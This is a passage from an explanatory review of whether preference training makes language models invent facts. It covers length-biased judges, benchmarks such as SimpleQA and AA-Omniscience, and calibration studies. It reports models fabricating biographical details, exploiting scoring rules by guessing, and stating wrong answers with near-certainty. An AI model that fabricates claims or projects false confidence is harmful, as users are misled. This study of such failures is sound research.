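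It doesn't work at all for Garrow. If a model took a true fact about Garrow from an old engineering journal, a checker using Wikipedia would mark it as unsupported. All 183 subjects in the study had Wikipedia pages, so the study left out many of the people a model is least likely to know about.

Researchers can check for hallucination without a reference text by asking a model about made-up people, because any specific claim about them is an invention. But a model can pass this test by declining every request, so researchers also need to ask it questions that have known answers.

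### Longer answers and better formatting

Public rankings of assistants mostly measure preference. LMArena is a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they like better. AlpacaEval instead uses a language model to compare each answer with a baseline model's answer to the same instruction. In both rankings, longer answers tend to win more often, as they do in the preference data used for training.

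Both projects adjust for this statistically. They extend a formula like the Bradley-Terry one, so that the difference in score between two answers becomes

(difference between the models) + g × (difference in length)

The fitted value of g measures how strongly judges favor length when the same models are compared on many requests. Length-controlled AlpacaEval then calculates what the win rate would be if the responses were equally long. LMArena's style control adjusts for both length and formatting, such as headings, lists and bold type.

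The win rate of 65% from the 100 questions corresponds to a score difference of about 0.62. If, for illustration, the trained model's answers were longer and length accounted for 0.40 of that difference, the remaining 0.22 would correspond to a win rate of about 55%.

Adjusting for length and formatting is useful when a judge likes long answers, but the adjusted score still doesn't measure accuracy. An invented answer such as "She was born in 1904" is barely longer than "I don't know" and has no headings or bold type, so if a judge prefers it, the adjustment removes almost none of that preference. A preference for a confident tone also remains, unless the formula includes a measure of tone.

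The length correction may also remove something users value. A longer biography of Napoleon may be better because it contains more true facts, while a longer one of Garrow may only add fabricated claims. Because it uses a single value of g, the correction treats both differences as effects of length. The adjusted result estimates how answers of equal length would compare, but the user still receives the long answer with all its errors.

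A judge without the facts can't correct this. When ChatGPT checked biographies without Wikipedia, it overrated them all and ranked Perplexity last, although people had found Perplexity the most accurate of the three systems. Adding more judges helps little if they all lack the same facts, because their errors won't cancel out.

Model judges do much better when given a reference answer. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) used ChatGPT to compare short answers with known solutions. They read 300 of the graded answers themselves and disagreed with the grader on only two. The judge has to check whether two answers mean the same thing, which is far easier than recalling who received an obscure award in 2010.

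### Misconceptions are a different problem

TruthfulQA measures truth instead of preference, and developers have often used it to show that a training method reduces hallucination. But its questions are about popular misconceptions, not gaps in a model's knowledge like the one about Garrow.

Training that corrects common misconceptions may do nothing to stop a model from guessing when it doesn't know the answer. Raters can easily spot a well-known myth, so preference training can teach a model to reject it. Kalai and colleagues note that earlier research found that RLHF and DPO reduce conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, but they argue that models still guess after such training. A model's TruthfulQA score could therefore rise even as it invents more facts, such as people's birthdays.

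The test also does little to distinguish between strong models, because their scores are too close to the maximum. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) lists it with TriviaQA and Natural Questions among older tests that modern models have saturated.

### Tests that record "I don't know"

Wei and colleagues designed SimpleQA to test whether models "know what they know". It contains 4,326 short questions, each with a single answer that two people found independently. Question writers at OpenAI kept a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI models was wrong, which made the test hard. A grader marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. About 3% of the questions have faults, such as reliable sources that disagree on the answer.

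The headline figure is an F-score, which combines accuracy with the share of attempted answers that are right. If c, i and n are the numbers of correct, incorrect and declined answers, then

F = 2c / (2c + 2i + n)

Wei and colleagues point out a loophole in this score: a guess with more than a 50% chance of being right always raises it. The formula implies that guesses less likely to be right can also raise it. Turning one refusal into an attempt adds 1 to the denominator and, on average, twice the chance of being right to the numerator, so guessing raises the score whenever that chance is more than half the current F-score.

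In the 100-question example, the F-score before training is 37.5%, so a guess raises the score if it has more than about a 19% chance of being right. The extra answers are right 20% of the time, so the F-score rises to 37.9% despite 24 additional errors.

SimpleQA Verified keeps the same score but uses a cleaned-up set of questions, which Haas and colleagues at Google cut to 1,000. They removed near-duplicates, including most of the 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, and specified how close a numerical answer has to be to count as correct. They also told the grader to mark a response as not attempted if it listed several possible answers without choosing one. The table shows three of their results from September 2025, for models without web search.

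| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 43.6% | 1.1% | 55.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2% | 16.3% | 64.5% | 28.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.8% | 69.1% | 3.1% | 28.2% |

Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash have almost the same F-score, but Flash gave more than four times as many wrong answers. The F-score alone doesn't show this difference, so assessing hallucination requires the three middle columns. Allowing web search makes nearly every answer correct, so search must be off for the test to measure a model's recall.

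The testing company Artificial Analysis uses a score that counts errors against the model. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident, and that abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer. The main score is

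100 × (correct - incorrect) / (all questions)

so a model that gives as many wrong answers as right ones gets 0. Partly correct answers and refusals also count as 0.

Jackson and colleagues separately report a "hallucination rate", which they define as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get fully right. It estimates how often a model answers wrongly when it doesn't know the answer. For the 100 questions, the main score falls from 0 to -18 and the hallucination rate rises from 43% (30 out of 70) to 84% (54 out of 64), while the share of attempted answers that are wrong rises only from 50% to 60%. When two studies report different hallucination rates, it helps to check first whether they used the same denominator.

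Jackson and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the main score. A model that declined every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested in 2025. No model came close to this, since even the most cautious one attempted 42% of the questions. The hallucination rate is easier to improve by abstaining than the main score is. Artificial Analysis reported that MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate on its ranking earlier in 2026, at 1%. The model rarely gave a wrong answer when it lacked the right one, but the rate doesn't measure how many questions it got right.

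In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its AA-Omniscience benchmark, replacing questions that had become too easy or were already public and correcting faulty ones. Scores fell by two points on average. The best scores are still much higher than on the first version, where Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8 and only three models scored above 0. On *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

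Other models lead on accuracy and hallucination rate when these are measured separately. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%. Combined with its main score, this implies that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon's published figures imply that it answered about 59% correctly and 5% wrongly, so Fable gave about 9 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones per 100 questions than Carbon. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but its main score is outside the top three, so it can't have answered more than about half the questions correctly.

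These results show that a model can know a great deal and still decline when it lacks an answer. They aren't evidence for or against preference training, since the models differ in nearly every other respect too. But they are relevant to Kalai and colleagues' demand that the main tests stop rewarding guesses. The company's overall Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests, now weights accuracy on AA-Omniscience at 10% and avoiding hallucination at 5%.

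None of these scoring rules gives credit for warning the user that an answer may be wrong. On SimpleQA Verified, "It may be the case that Obama's child is named James" counts as wrong, just as it would without the hedge. These tests can therefore measure whether a model makes more false statements, but not whether it states them more confidently.

The tests also don't show whether a model lacks a fact or fails to recall it. In the Parametric part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), Wikipedia supports every answer, so a model has probably encountered the fact in training. The test includes only questions that interest many users and that models found difficult. A model's wrong answers may therefore involve many facts that it has stored but can't recall, as well as some that it never learned.

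### A comparison that would isolate preference training

A researcher could isolate the effect of preference training by keeping one supervised fine-tuned model as a baseline and training three copies of it on the same pairs of answers. The first copy would learn from ordinary human preferences. The second would train for equally long, but with the preferred answer in each pair chosen at random, to show the effect of further training in general. The third would use labels from people who had carefully checked the facts. If only the first copy made up more information than the baseline, the raters' judgements would be the likely cause. If the third copy did so too, the problem might lie in the answers themselves, as it may have for the biographies written with retrieval.

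Terven and colleagues used similar controls when they compared ways of rewarding abstention. All their reinforcement learning runs started from the same model and used the same questions in the same order. In one version, the confidence target in the prompt varied but the penalty for an error stayed the same, to test whether matching the penalty to the target mattered. They chose their main comparisons before looking at the test results, and repeated each kind of training three times with different random settings.

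Every version should then answer identical prompts without web search. Half the tests could invite the model to say "I don't know", and half could only ask the question. AA-Omniscience invites the model to abstain, so its results may not carry over to users who never mention that option. Comparing the two halves would show whether training had reduced the model's ability to recognize a gap in its knowledge or only its tendency to mention one unprompted.

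The researcher should sort the questions by what the base model knows, using repeated samples as Kang and colleagues and Gekhman and colleagues did. The sorting has to happen before anyone sees the trained models' answers, because choosing questions that one version got wrong would make that version look worse than it is. Some of its errors would be bad luck, and another version could get the same questions right by chance.

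A few direct questions about the underlying facts would make the sorting more reliable. Hu and colleagues included such questions in a test with 2,925 descriptions of scientists, each containing a detail that ruled out one of two candidates. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% across eight model configurations, and many of the errors involved facts the model knew.

For biographies and other long answers, researchers should compare the models' answers at their natural length and again with a limit on the number of claims. The first comparison shows what users would receive, and the second shows whether the model has become less accurate or merely wordier. An adjusted win rate can't replace either comparison. People should also check a sample of claims from each version against good sources, in case one version's style leads the automatic checker to accept more false claims.

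The results should include the numbers of right, wrong and declined answers for each level of familiarity, and for long answers also the numbers of true and false claims. It would also help to show how each question's result changed, because different changes can produce the same totals. In the 100-question example, the model may have turned 30 refusals into 6 right answers and 24 wrong ones. Or it may have turned them into 16 right answers and 14 wrong ones, while getting 10 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly. In the first case training mostly taught the model to guess, and in the second it also damaged the model's use of what it knew.

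## False claims before and after preference training

Three well-known experiments compared a preference-trained model with the supervised fine-tuned model it started from, which is the right baseline for this question. But none of them used both people's judgements and requests for facts the model might lack.

| Models | Who judged the answers | What the test asked for | Could the model lack the facts? |
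|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | People | Summaries and similar tasks based on a supplied text | Rarely, because the text contains them |
| Llama 2 70B | The model itself | Biographies and other factual answers | Often |
| Pythia and Llama 7B | People | A choice between given answers, mostly about misconceptions | Sometimes, but it can't decline or write its own answer |

The Llama 2 experiment is the most informative about unfamiliar requests. It suggests that preference training adds false claims mainly by making answers longer, and that supervised fine-tuning lowers factual precision more than preference training does.

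### InstructGPT had the text in front of it

OpenAI's results for InstructGPT support opposite conclusions about preference training, depending on which model is the baseline. Ouyang and colleagues reported that the InstructGPT models made up information in 21% of tasks with a supplied text, compared with 41% for GPT-3. OpenAI's announcement of the models, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), also stated that they "make up facts less often". But in the results published with the announcement, the supervised fine-tuned model made up information least often.

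| | GPT-3 | After supervised fine-tuning | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with made-up information (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| TruthfulQA score (higher is better) | 22.4% | 20.6% | 41.3% |

The RLHF stage more than doubled the rate of made-up information, although alignment training as a whole cut it by more than half. People who cite InstructGPT as a case of RLHF making hallucination worse are therefore right about this test. The announcement gives a rate of 17.2% for InstructGPT and the study gives 21%. The reason for the difference is unclear, but RLHF looks harmful with either figure.

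However, the evidence is limited. Contractors marked whether each answer contained made-up information. OpenAI had so few examples that it pooled the results across three model sizes. Summarization, extraction and questions about a supplied text accounted for less than 9% of the customer requests in the reward model's data.

OpenAI's instructions to its raters may also have contributed. When helpfulness conflicted with truthfulness or harmlessness, OpenAI told raters to prioritize helpfulness in the training data but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation, so the reward gave truthfulness less weight than the evaluation did. The increase might have been smaller if raters had used the same priorities for both.

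Raters' preferences also influenced the supervised model. OpenAI trained it for 16 passes through the example answers and used the reward model's scores to choose which version to keep. The comparison is therefore between a model that raters' preferences helped to select and one that learned from them directly.

The main problem is that the supplied text contains the facts the model needs, so the test doesn't cover requests that go beyond what the model knows. The test would also penalize a summary of Edith Garrow's obituary for a true addition, such as a bridge that the model learned about in training but the obituary leaves out. A model that had learned to write fuller answers could therefore do worse without becoming more likely to invent a birthday.

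On TruthfulQA, supervised fine-tuning made little difference and RLHF nearly doubled the score. The exception was the smallest InstructGPT model (1.3 billion parameters), which did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size. Since the questions are about popular misconceptions, the improvement doesn't show that the models guessed less when they didn't know the answer.

In one version of the test, Ouyang and colleagues told the models to reply "I have no comment" when they weren't certain of the answer. The RLHF models tended to give truthful but uninformative replies, while GPT-3 was more likely to state a falsehood with confidence. So RLHF doesn't necessarily stop a model from declining to answer when it's instructed to. Supervised fine-tuning may explain some of the difference, though, because GPT-3 hadn't had that either.

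### Longer biographies, more errors

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues gave Llama 2 70B standard alignment training before trying their own remedy. They started with supervised fine-tuning on 3,200 requests with human-written answers. The resulting model then wrote several answers to each of about 20,000 more requests and graded them for how well they followed the instructions. They then used DPO to train the model to prefer its highest-graded answers, so no person judged any of the preference pairs.

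They tested each version on biographies of 183 people, as in their pilot with the smaller Llama 2 7B. The table also includes Llama 2 Chat, the assistant Meta made from the same base model.

| Model | Factual precision | True claims per biography | False claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, with five examples in the prompt | 53.1% | 15.3 | 13.5 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 44.7% | 21.1 | 26.8 |
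| After supervised fine-tuning and DPO | 42.3% | 24.6 | 35.0 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 33.2% | 23.4 | 43.6 |

Precision fell by 10.8 points from the base model to the DPO model, and 8.4 points of that drop occurred during supervised fine-tuning. The increase in false claims was split more evenly between the two stages, with supervised fine-tuning adding 13.3 per biography and DPO adding another 8.2.

The comparison with the base model is less reliable than the one between the two later stages. The base model's prompt included five examples, which probably influenced how much it wrote. Its biographies contained about 29 claims each, compared with about 48 for the supervised model, whose prompt contained only the request. Different examples might have led to longer biographies with more errors.

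DPO also made the biographies 22% longer, with 24% more claims. If the DPO model had been as accurate as the supervised one, the additional claims would have added about 6.6 false ones per biography. The actual increase was 8.2, so greater length accounts for roughly four-fifths of it and lower accuracy for the rest.

Preference training still contributed to the increase in false claims, because the model's grades favored long, detailed answers and DPO taught it to write more of them. But the result suggests that limiting length, or not rewarding it, could prevent much of the increase.

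About 30% of the net additional claims were true, compared with 44% of the supervised model's claims. This fits Min and colleagues' finding that claims become less accurate towards the end of a biography.

Two of the biographies illustrate the difference. For Marianne McAndrew, a name that is rare in training text, the DPO model wrote a detailed biography with many errors, while the supervised model wrote a fairly short one. For Ji Sung, a more common name, every version wrote a detailed and mostly correct biography. These are only two examples, which the researchers selected as illustrations, but they are consistent with a learned preference for detail doing the most harm when the model knew little about the person.

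### When longer answers add more truth than error

Lin, Gao and colleagues also tested the models on 241 fact-based requests from AlpacaEval and 141 requests from the FAVA collection. The results were better for DPO.

| Requests | Stage | Factual precision | True claims per answer | False claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | Supervised fine-tuning | 38.6% | 16.7 | 29.0 |
| AlpacaEval | Plus DPO | 41.6% | 22.9 | 34.6 |
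| FAVA | Supervised fine-tuning | 54.4% | 21.2 | 25.8 |
| FAVA | Plus DPO | 52.9% | 28.1 | 26.8 |

On AlpacaEval, precision rose by three points even though answers contained, on average, 5.6 more false claims. On FAVA, DPO added about seven true claims for each false one, but precision, which is averaged across answers regardless of length, fell slightly. The share of all claims that were true rose from 45% to 51%.

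The answers to both sets of requests became more than 60% longer, but the number of claims grew by only 26% on AlpacaEval and 17% on FAVA. Much of the extra text must have been explanation or other material without separate factual claims. In biographies, the number of claims grew about as fast as the text.

About 70% of the additional claims were false for biographies, 47% for AlpacaEval and 13% for FAVA. One possible explanation is that the claims added in longer answers are more often false when a request goes beyond what the model knows, but Lin, Gao and colleagues didn't sort the requests by familiarity, and the sets differ in other ways. The supervised model had its lowest precision on AlpacaEval, so biographies weren't clearly the hardest requests.

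The biography result did hold with a different starting model. Lin, Gao and colleagues repeated the DPO stage with a supervised model that had learned its factual answers from the base model's own writing. False claims rose from 19.5 to 28.7 per biography and true ones from 19.9 to 24.0, while precision fell by 3.2 points. The increase in false claims was similar to that for the model that had learned from people's answers, but the final number was lower.

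When Lin, Gao and colleagues ranked the answers by factual precision instead, the same algorithm, DPO, reduced false claims from 26.8 to 23.9 per biography. The earlier increase must therefore have come from which answers the ratings favored, not from DPO itself.

An automatic checker produced all these figures, so small differences in precision may be unreliable. The 2.4-point fall after DPO could partly reflect a change in style rather than accuracy. The rise in false claims is harder to dismiss, because they increased by almost a third and did so again in the second run.

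It is less clear how far the result applies to human preferences. The model graded its own answers without looking anything up, so, like a human rater who can't check a biography, it usually couldn't recognize an error about a person it knew little about. But human raters might favor long answers less than the model did, or be more suspicious of detailed answers about obscure people.

Meta trained Llama 2 Chat with RLHF on people's judgements. It made more false claims per biography than any other version, and slightly fewer true claims than the DPO model. Its precision was 39.3% on AlpacaEval and 47.5% on FAVA, also below the DPO model's. However, Meta also used its own data for supervised fine-tuning, and the comparison doesn't include the model from before RLHF, so the low precision might come from either supervised fine-tuning or RLHF.

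### Human preferences on a test of misconceptions

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, used human preferences and followed the same models through each stage of training. They trained Llama 7B and three sizes of Pythia, an open model family made for research. They used about 100,000 pairs of answers from a public dataset that Anthropic collected to make assistants helpful and harmless.

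Each model first learned to imitate the preferred answers. Li and colleagues then trained one copy with RLHF and another with DPO. The reward model for RLHF scored the preferred answer higher in 69% of new pairs, so it roughly predicted the raters' choices.

To test their truthfulness, the models were given all 817 TruthfulQA questions in multiple-choice form, such as whether more people are alive today than have died in the past. Accuracy after RLHF or DPO was on average 25% lower than in the base models. This appears to be a relative change, so a model that began at 40% would have ended at about 30%.

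Supervised fine-tuning caused most of the decrease in truthfulness, as it had with the precision of the biographies Llama 2 wrote. Li and colleagues concluded that RLHF and DPO also reduced truthfulness, but by less.

This division only partly separates imitation from preference, because the answers that the models imitated in supervised fine-tuning were the ones raters had preferred. If raters chose agreeable but inaccurate answers, the models could have learned to give such answers before RLHF or DPO began. OpenAI's supervised data separate the two more cleanly because contractors wrote them from scratch.

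The test is also a poor measure of how often the model invents facts. The model has to choose one of four or five answers, so it can't make up a name, write an overlong biography or answer "I don't know". A drop in accuracy could mean that the model has become more likely to repeat myths or worse at multiple-choice tests.

Some of the lost accuracy could reflect formatting, if training made the models wordier. The instructions asked the models to repeat the correct option, and a response that repeated none of the options couldn't count as correct. The smallest Pythia base model followed this format 91.8% of the time and the Llama 7B base model always did, but Li and colleagues don't give rates for the models after training.

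The decrease also conflicts with OpenAI's results, in which RLHF nearly doubled the TruthfulQA score. Model size may partly explain the difference, since Li and colleagues' largest model had about seven billion parameters and the only OpenAI model that didn't improve was the smallest. Li and colleagues expect larger models to follow the same trend as theirs, but they didn't test any. The experiments also used different raters, and OpenAI's models wrote their answers while Li and colleagues' models chose from a list.

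Lin, Gao and colleagues also tested Llama 2 70B on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA and measured an accuracy of 30.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 30.5% after DPO. Accuracy barely changed, although DPO had added eight false claims to the average biography. Llama 2 Chat, whose biographies contained the most errors, scored highest, at 32.2%. A stable or improved TruthfulQA score is therefore poor evidence that preference training hasn't increased hallucination.

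### Assistants and their base models

More recent comparisons use stronger models, but many combine several kinds of training. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five base models with the finished assistants made from them, using about 22,000 factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, many of them about little-known subjects. Every assistant gave fewer correct answers than its base model.

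| Model | Correct answers, base model | Correct answers, assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52.3% | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.9% | 37.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.3% | 45.6% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 57.7% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 51.0% | 43.4% |

A loss of eight to eleven points in all five pairs is unlikely to be due to chance. It agrees with the results for Llama 2 biographies, where the base model had the highest precision. But the loss was measured across alignment training as a whole, so we can't tell how much of it happened at the preference stage.

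Lower accuracy also doesn't show that the assistants made more things up. The grading marked a response correct if it contained an accepted answer and incorrect otherwise, so abstentions counted as incorrect. An assistant that declined ten questions its base model had answered correctly would lose as much accuracy as if it had invented ten answers. The conditions differed too, since the base models saw solved examples and the assistants answered in their usual chat format.

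Refusals made a large difference in *Stick to What You Know*, where Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) compared three versions of Qwen 3 4B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They made two of the versions by fine-tuning the base model only on example answers, using about 3,500 OpenAssistant examples for one and the much larger Tülu 3 collection for the other. The third was Alibaba's finished assistant. They asked each version for biographies of 500 people with Wikipedia pages. The figures for unsupported claims follow from the other columns.

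| Version of Qwen 3 4B | Biographies declined | Share of claims supported | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, OpenAssistant | 4 | 36.0% | 5,061 | about 9,000 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, Tülu 3 data | 1 | 34.4% | 2,689 | about 5,100 |
| Alibaba's finished assistant | 243 | 60.5% | 6,100 | about 4,000 |

The finished assistant declined almost half the requests, but it still made more supported claims and fewer unsupported ones than either of the other versions. Full alignment training can therefore produce a model that refuses to write about many unfamiliar people, although the simplest argument against preference training implies the opposite.

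The biographies it did write still averaged about 15 unsupported claims each, compared with 18 for the version trained on OpenAssistant and 10 for the version trained on Tülu 3 data. The Tülu version's biographies were much shorter, with about 16 claims instead of 39. When Alibaba's assistant answered, it gave far more correct information than the Tülu version, but also made more mistakes.

The assistant also did better on 500 subjects from computing, culture, finance and other fields, about half of which have no Wikipedia page. It declined 85 of the requests, while the supervised versions declined one or two. About 86% of the assistant's claims had support, compared with 79% for the version trained on Tülu 3 data and 77% for the other supervised version.

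These improvements can't be credited to preference training, because Alibaba's assistant also differs from the two supervised versions in its example answers. Becker and colleagues got a similar number of refused biographies, 252, with supervised fine-tuning alone, by removing from the example answers any claims that the base model couldn't recall. Alibaba may have taught its assistant to decline at any stage of training.

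Becker and colleagues also report a version of FActScore that counts a refusal as a perfectly accurate answer. By that measure, Alibaba's assistant scored 79.3% on biographies and the version trained on OpenAssistant scored 34.1%. Much of this gap comes from refusals, so the 60.5% in the table is a better guide to the accuracy of the biographies a user would see.

### Training that comes after

Later training can also change how much a model hallucinates. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) compares ordinary assistants with models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning or on long written-out reasoning. It pairs DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with QwQ-32B, among others. The reasoning models had much higher error rates on three hallucination tests.

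This result is weak evidence about the effect of people's preferences, because reasoning models learn largely from problems with checkable answers. But it does show why the effect of preference training is hard to measure in the finished model. A later stage could raise the hallucination rate, which an observer might blame on RLHF, or lower it enough to hide an increase that RLHF caused.

Some of the pairs can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the smaller reasoning models learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's output, which is a form of supervised fine-tuning. In one of the three tests, the model judges supplied answers and a wrong judgement counts as a hallucination, so a model could do badly without inventing anything.

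Other studies take the "before" measurement too late, after earlier training has already influenced the baseline. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) tests ordinary DPO and a modified version on seven open models, but what it calls the "base model" is an instruction-tuned assistant. Before any of the new training, a model judge found noticeable factual errors in between 7% and 43% of the answers, depending on the assistant. Such an experiment can measure the effect of another round of DPO, but not the effect of preference training on a model that has had none.

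### Falling error rates between releases

Developers often report that a new model hallucinates less than the last one. This was true of InstructGPT, even though its RLHF stage had increased the rate of hallucination.

Commercial releases now differ in many more ways. Suppose one release gives 40 wrong answers to 100 unfamiliar questions. In the next release, better training text removes 10 of those errors, a reward for abstention removes 15, and preference training adds 5. The new release gives 20 wrong answers, so its developer can correctly announce that errors have fallen by half. An outside researcher who could test only the two releases could not detect the five errors that preference training added.

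Falling error rates are evidence against the strong claim that preference training inevitably makes models invent answers often. The best score on AA-Omniscience, a benchmark that penalizes wrong answers, rose from 4.8 in 2025 to 54 in late 2026. If the leading models went through preference training, as commercial assistants usually do, other parts of their training outweighed any harm it did. Preference training might also have helped, if developers rewarded models for admitting they didn't know.

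Scores from each stage of a single model's training are much more useful, provided that they come from the same questions and include refusals. However, they describe only one sequence of training stages. In the Llama 2 experiments, DPO added eight or nine false claims per biography whichever supervised model it started from, but the final totals were 35.0 and 28.7. A developer who looked only at the DPO stage would miss this difference, which is almost as large as the effect of DPO.

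Openly documented families such as Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 are good candidates for this kind of test because their training has separate stages. But a rise in false claims after OLMo 3's DPO stage wouldn't necessarily reflect what people prefer, since nobody compared the two answers in many of its training pairs. To test the effect of human judgement, researchers would have to ask people to choose between the answers in those pairs, then rerun DPO from the same supervised model.

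## Confidence in wrong answers before and after training

Training can make a model riskier to rely on without changing its wrong answers, by making it more confident in them. In most recent comparisons, assistants are more confident in their errors than the base models they came from. Supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards all seem to contribute, so training on human preferences is at most part of the cause.

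### Three kinds of confidence

*Token probability* is the probability that a model gives to the text it writes. Suppose a model gives 1904 a probability of 0.3 as Edith Garrow's birth year and spreads the rest thinly over other years. It may well write "1904", and a user who sees only the text can't distinguish this guess from an answer with a probability of 0.97. Software with access to the probabilities could identify the guess, then withhold it or look up the year.

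*Stated confidence* is what the model writes about its own certainty, such as "I'm 90% sure" or "I think". Users can see it, but it doesn't have to match the token probability.

A model may also have *internal signs* of whether it knows a fact, regardless of what it writes. These are patterns in the network's activity, meaning the numbers it computes while processing a question. Researchers often look for them by training a simple classifier, called a probe, on activity recorded during right and wrong answers. If the probe can predict which new answers are wrong, the activity contains information about the model's errors.

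### Measuring calibration

The usual summary of calibration is the *expected calibration error*. Researchers sort answers into groups by confidence, measure the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, with more weight for larger groups:

expected calibration error = Σ (n / N) × |accuracy - confidence|

Here n is the number of answers in a group and N is the total. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It is 90% confident in 60 answers, of which 45 are right (75%). It is 50% confident in the other 40, of which 18 are right (45%). The gaps are 15 and 5 percentage points, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

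A model can have a low calibration error even if it is no more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. This model got 63% of its answers right, so if it had been 63% confident in every answer, its calibration error would have been zero, but users couldn't have used its confidence to decide which answers to check. Researchers therefore also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

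GPT-4 is an early and often cited example of calibration getting worse. In 2023, OpenAI reported a calibration error of 0.007 for the base model and 0.074 for the finished assistant on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. OpenAI used the probabilities of the four answer letters, so the result doesn't measure stated confidence. It also reflects alignment training as a whole, so the share due to preference training is unknown.

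### Newer assistants

Calibration declines more in several newer models. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared the base and assistant versions of six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on MMLU. With the same plain prompts, the assistants were 3.7 percentage points more accurate on average, but their calibration error was about 0.19, compared with 0.06 for the base models. The usual chat formatting raised the assistants' error to 0.22.

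The researchers also asked the models directly about their confidence. The table shows the average calibration error across the six models, with the assistants in their usual chat format.

| Measure of confidence | Base models | Assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer letter | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Probability of "true" when asked whether an answer is correct | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.61 |
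| Stated level, from "very low" to "very high" | 0.34 | 0.50 |

Base models were already bad at stating their confidence, and training made them worse at it. However, the lower three rows probably exaggerate the problem for ordinary use, because the researchers asked each model about all four options for every question, including the three wrong ones. A model that always claimed to be certain would have had a calibration error of 0.75, so these figures partly measure how readily a model accepts an answer it didn't choose.

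The assistants were also more confident in an answer when it was presented as their own than when it was presented as the user's. The average difference was 16 percentage points for the probability of "true", 18 for stated percentages and 27 for confidence levels stated in words. Sycophancy would have the opposite effect. Asking an assistant to rate the answer it has just given is therefore probably a poor check, and presenting the same answer as the user's would probably get a more cautious rating.

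Preference training may explain the rise in stated confidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that reward models used in RLHF favored responses that stated high confidence, regardless of their quality. This is consistent with the penalty for hedging in other reward models. When Leng and colleagues included confidence scores in the reward model's training, RLHF produced better calibrated models that performed about as well.

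### Near-certain errors on obscure subjects

MMLU questions come with four possible answers, unlike a request for Garrow's birth year. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang and colleagues asked open questions and counted the answers to which a model gave a probability of at least 0.95. The table shows these counts for the five base models and their assistants, out of about 22,000 questions. The last column is calculated from the others.

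| Model | Wrong, base → assistant | Right, base → assistant | Share wrong, base → assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 → 1,366 | 2,378 → 4,133 | 4% → 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 → 1,768 | 1,885 → 5,140 | 3% → 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 → 596 | 1,406 → 4,996 | 3% → 11% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 56 → 560 | 1,690 → 4,766 | 3% → 11% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 → 2,061 | 2,727 → 6,727 | 4% → 23% |

After training, near-certain errors increased by a factor of 10 to 35. Near-certain right answers also increased, by a factor of 1.7 to 3.6, so the assistants became more confident in general. But a well-calibrated model should get at most 5% of its near-certain answers wrong. All five base models met that standard, and none of the assistants did.

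The errors were most common on less-known subjects, those whose Wikipedia pages get between 10 and 10,000 views a month, but they also occurred on famous ones. One assistant gave a probability of 0.995 to the answer that Ian Fleming wrote *The Spy Who Came in from the Cold*, which is by John le Carré.

The automatic grading counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer, so a rise in confident refusals could have produced a similar pattern. Two annotators largely ruled this out by checking 500 of the near-certain errors and confirming 493 as false statements.

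"Near-certain" is a slight exaggeration, because Huang and colleagues used the geometric mean of the probabilities of each answer's pieces, which multiplies them and takes a root. An answer of three pieces reaches the 0.95 threshold at a total probability of 0.95 cubed, or about 0.86.

Software can't rely on disagreement between repeated answers to catch these errors. When the researchers sampled ten more answers with some randomness, 68% of the near-certain errors came back with the same false name. Some repetition was inevitable, because they had selected answers to which the model assigned a high probability. A stricter confidence filter doesn't help much either. Discarding the least certain fifth of the Mistral assistant's near-certain answers raised the accuracy of the rest from 74.6% to 77.7%.

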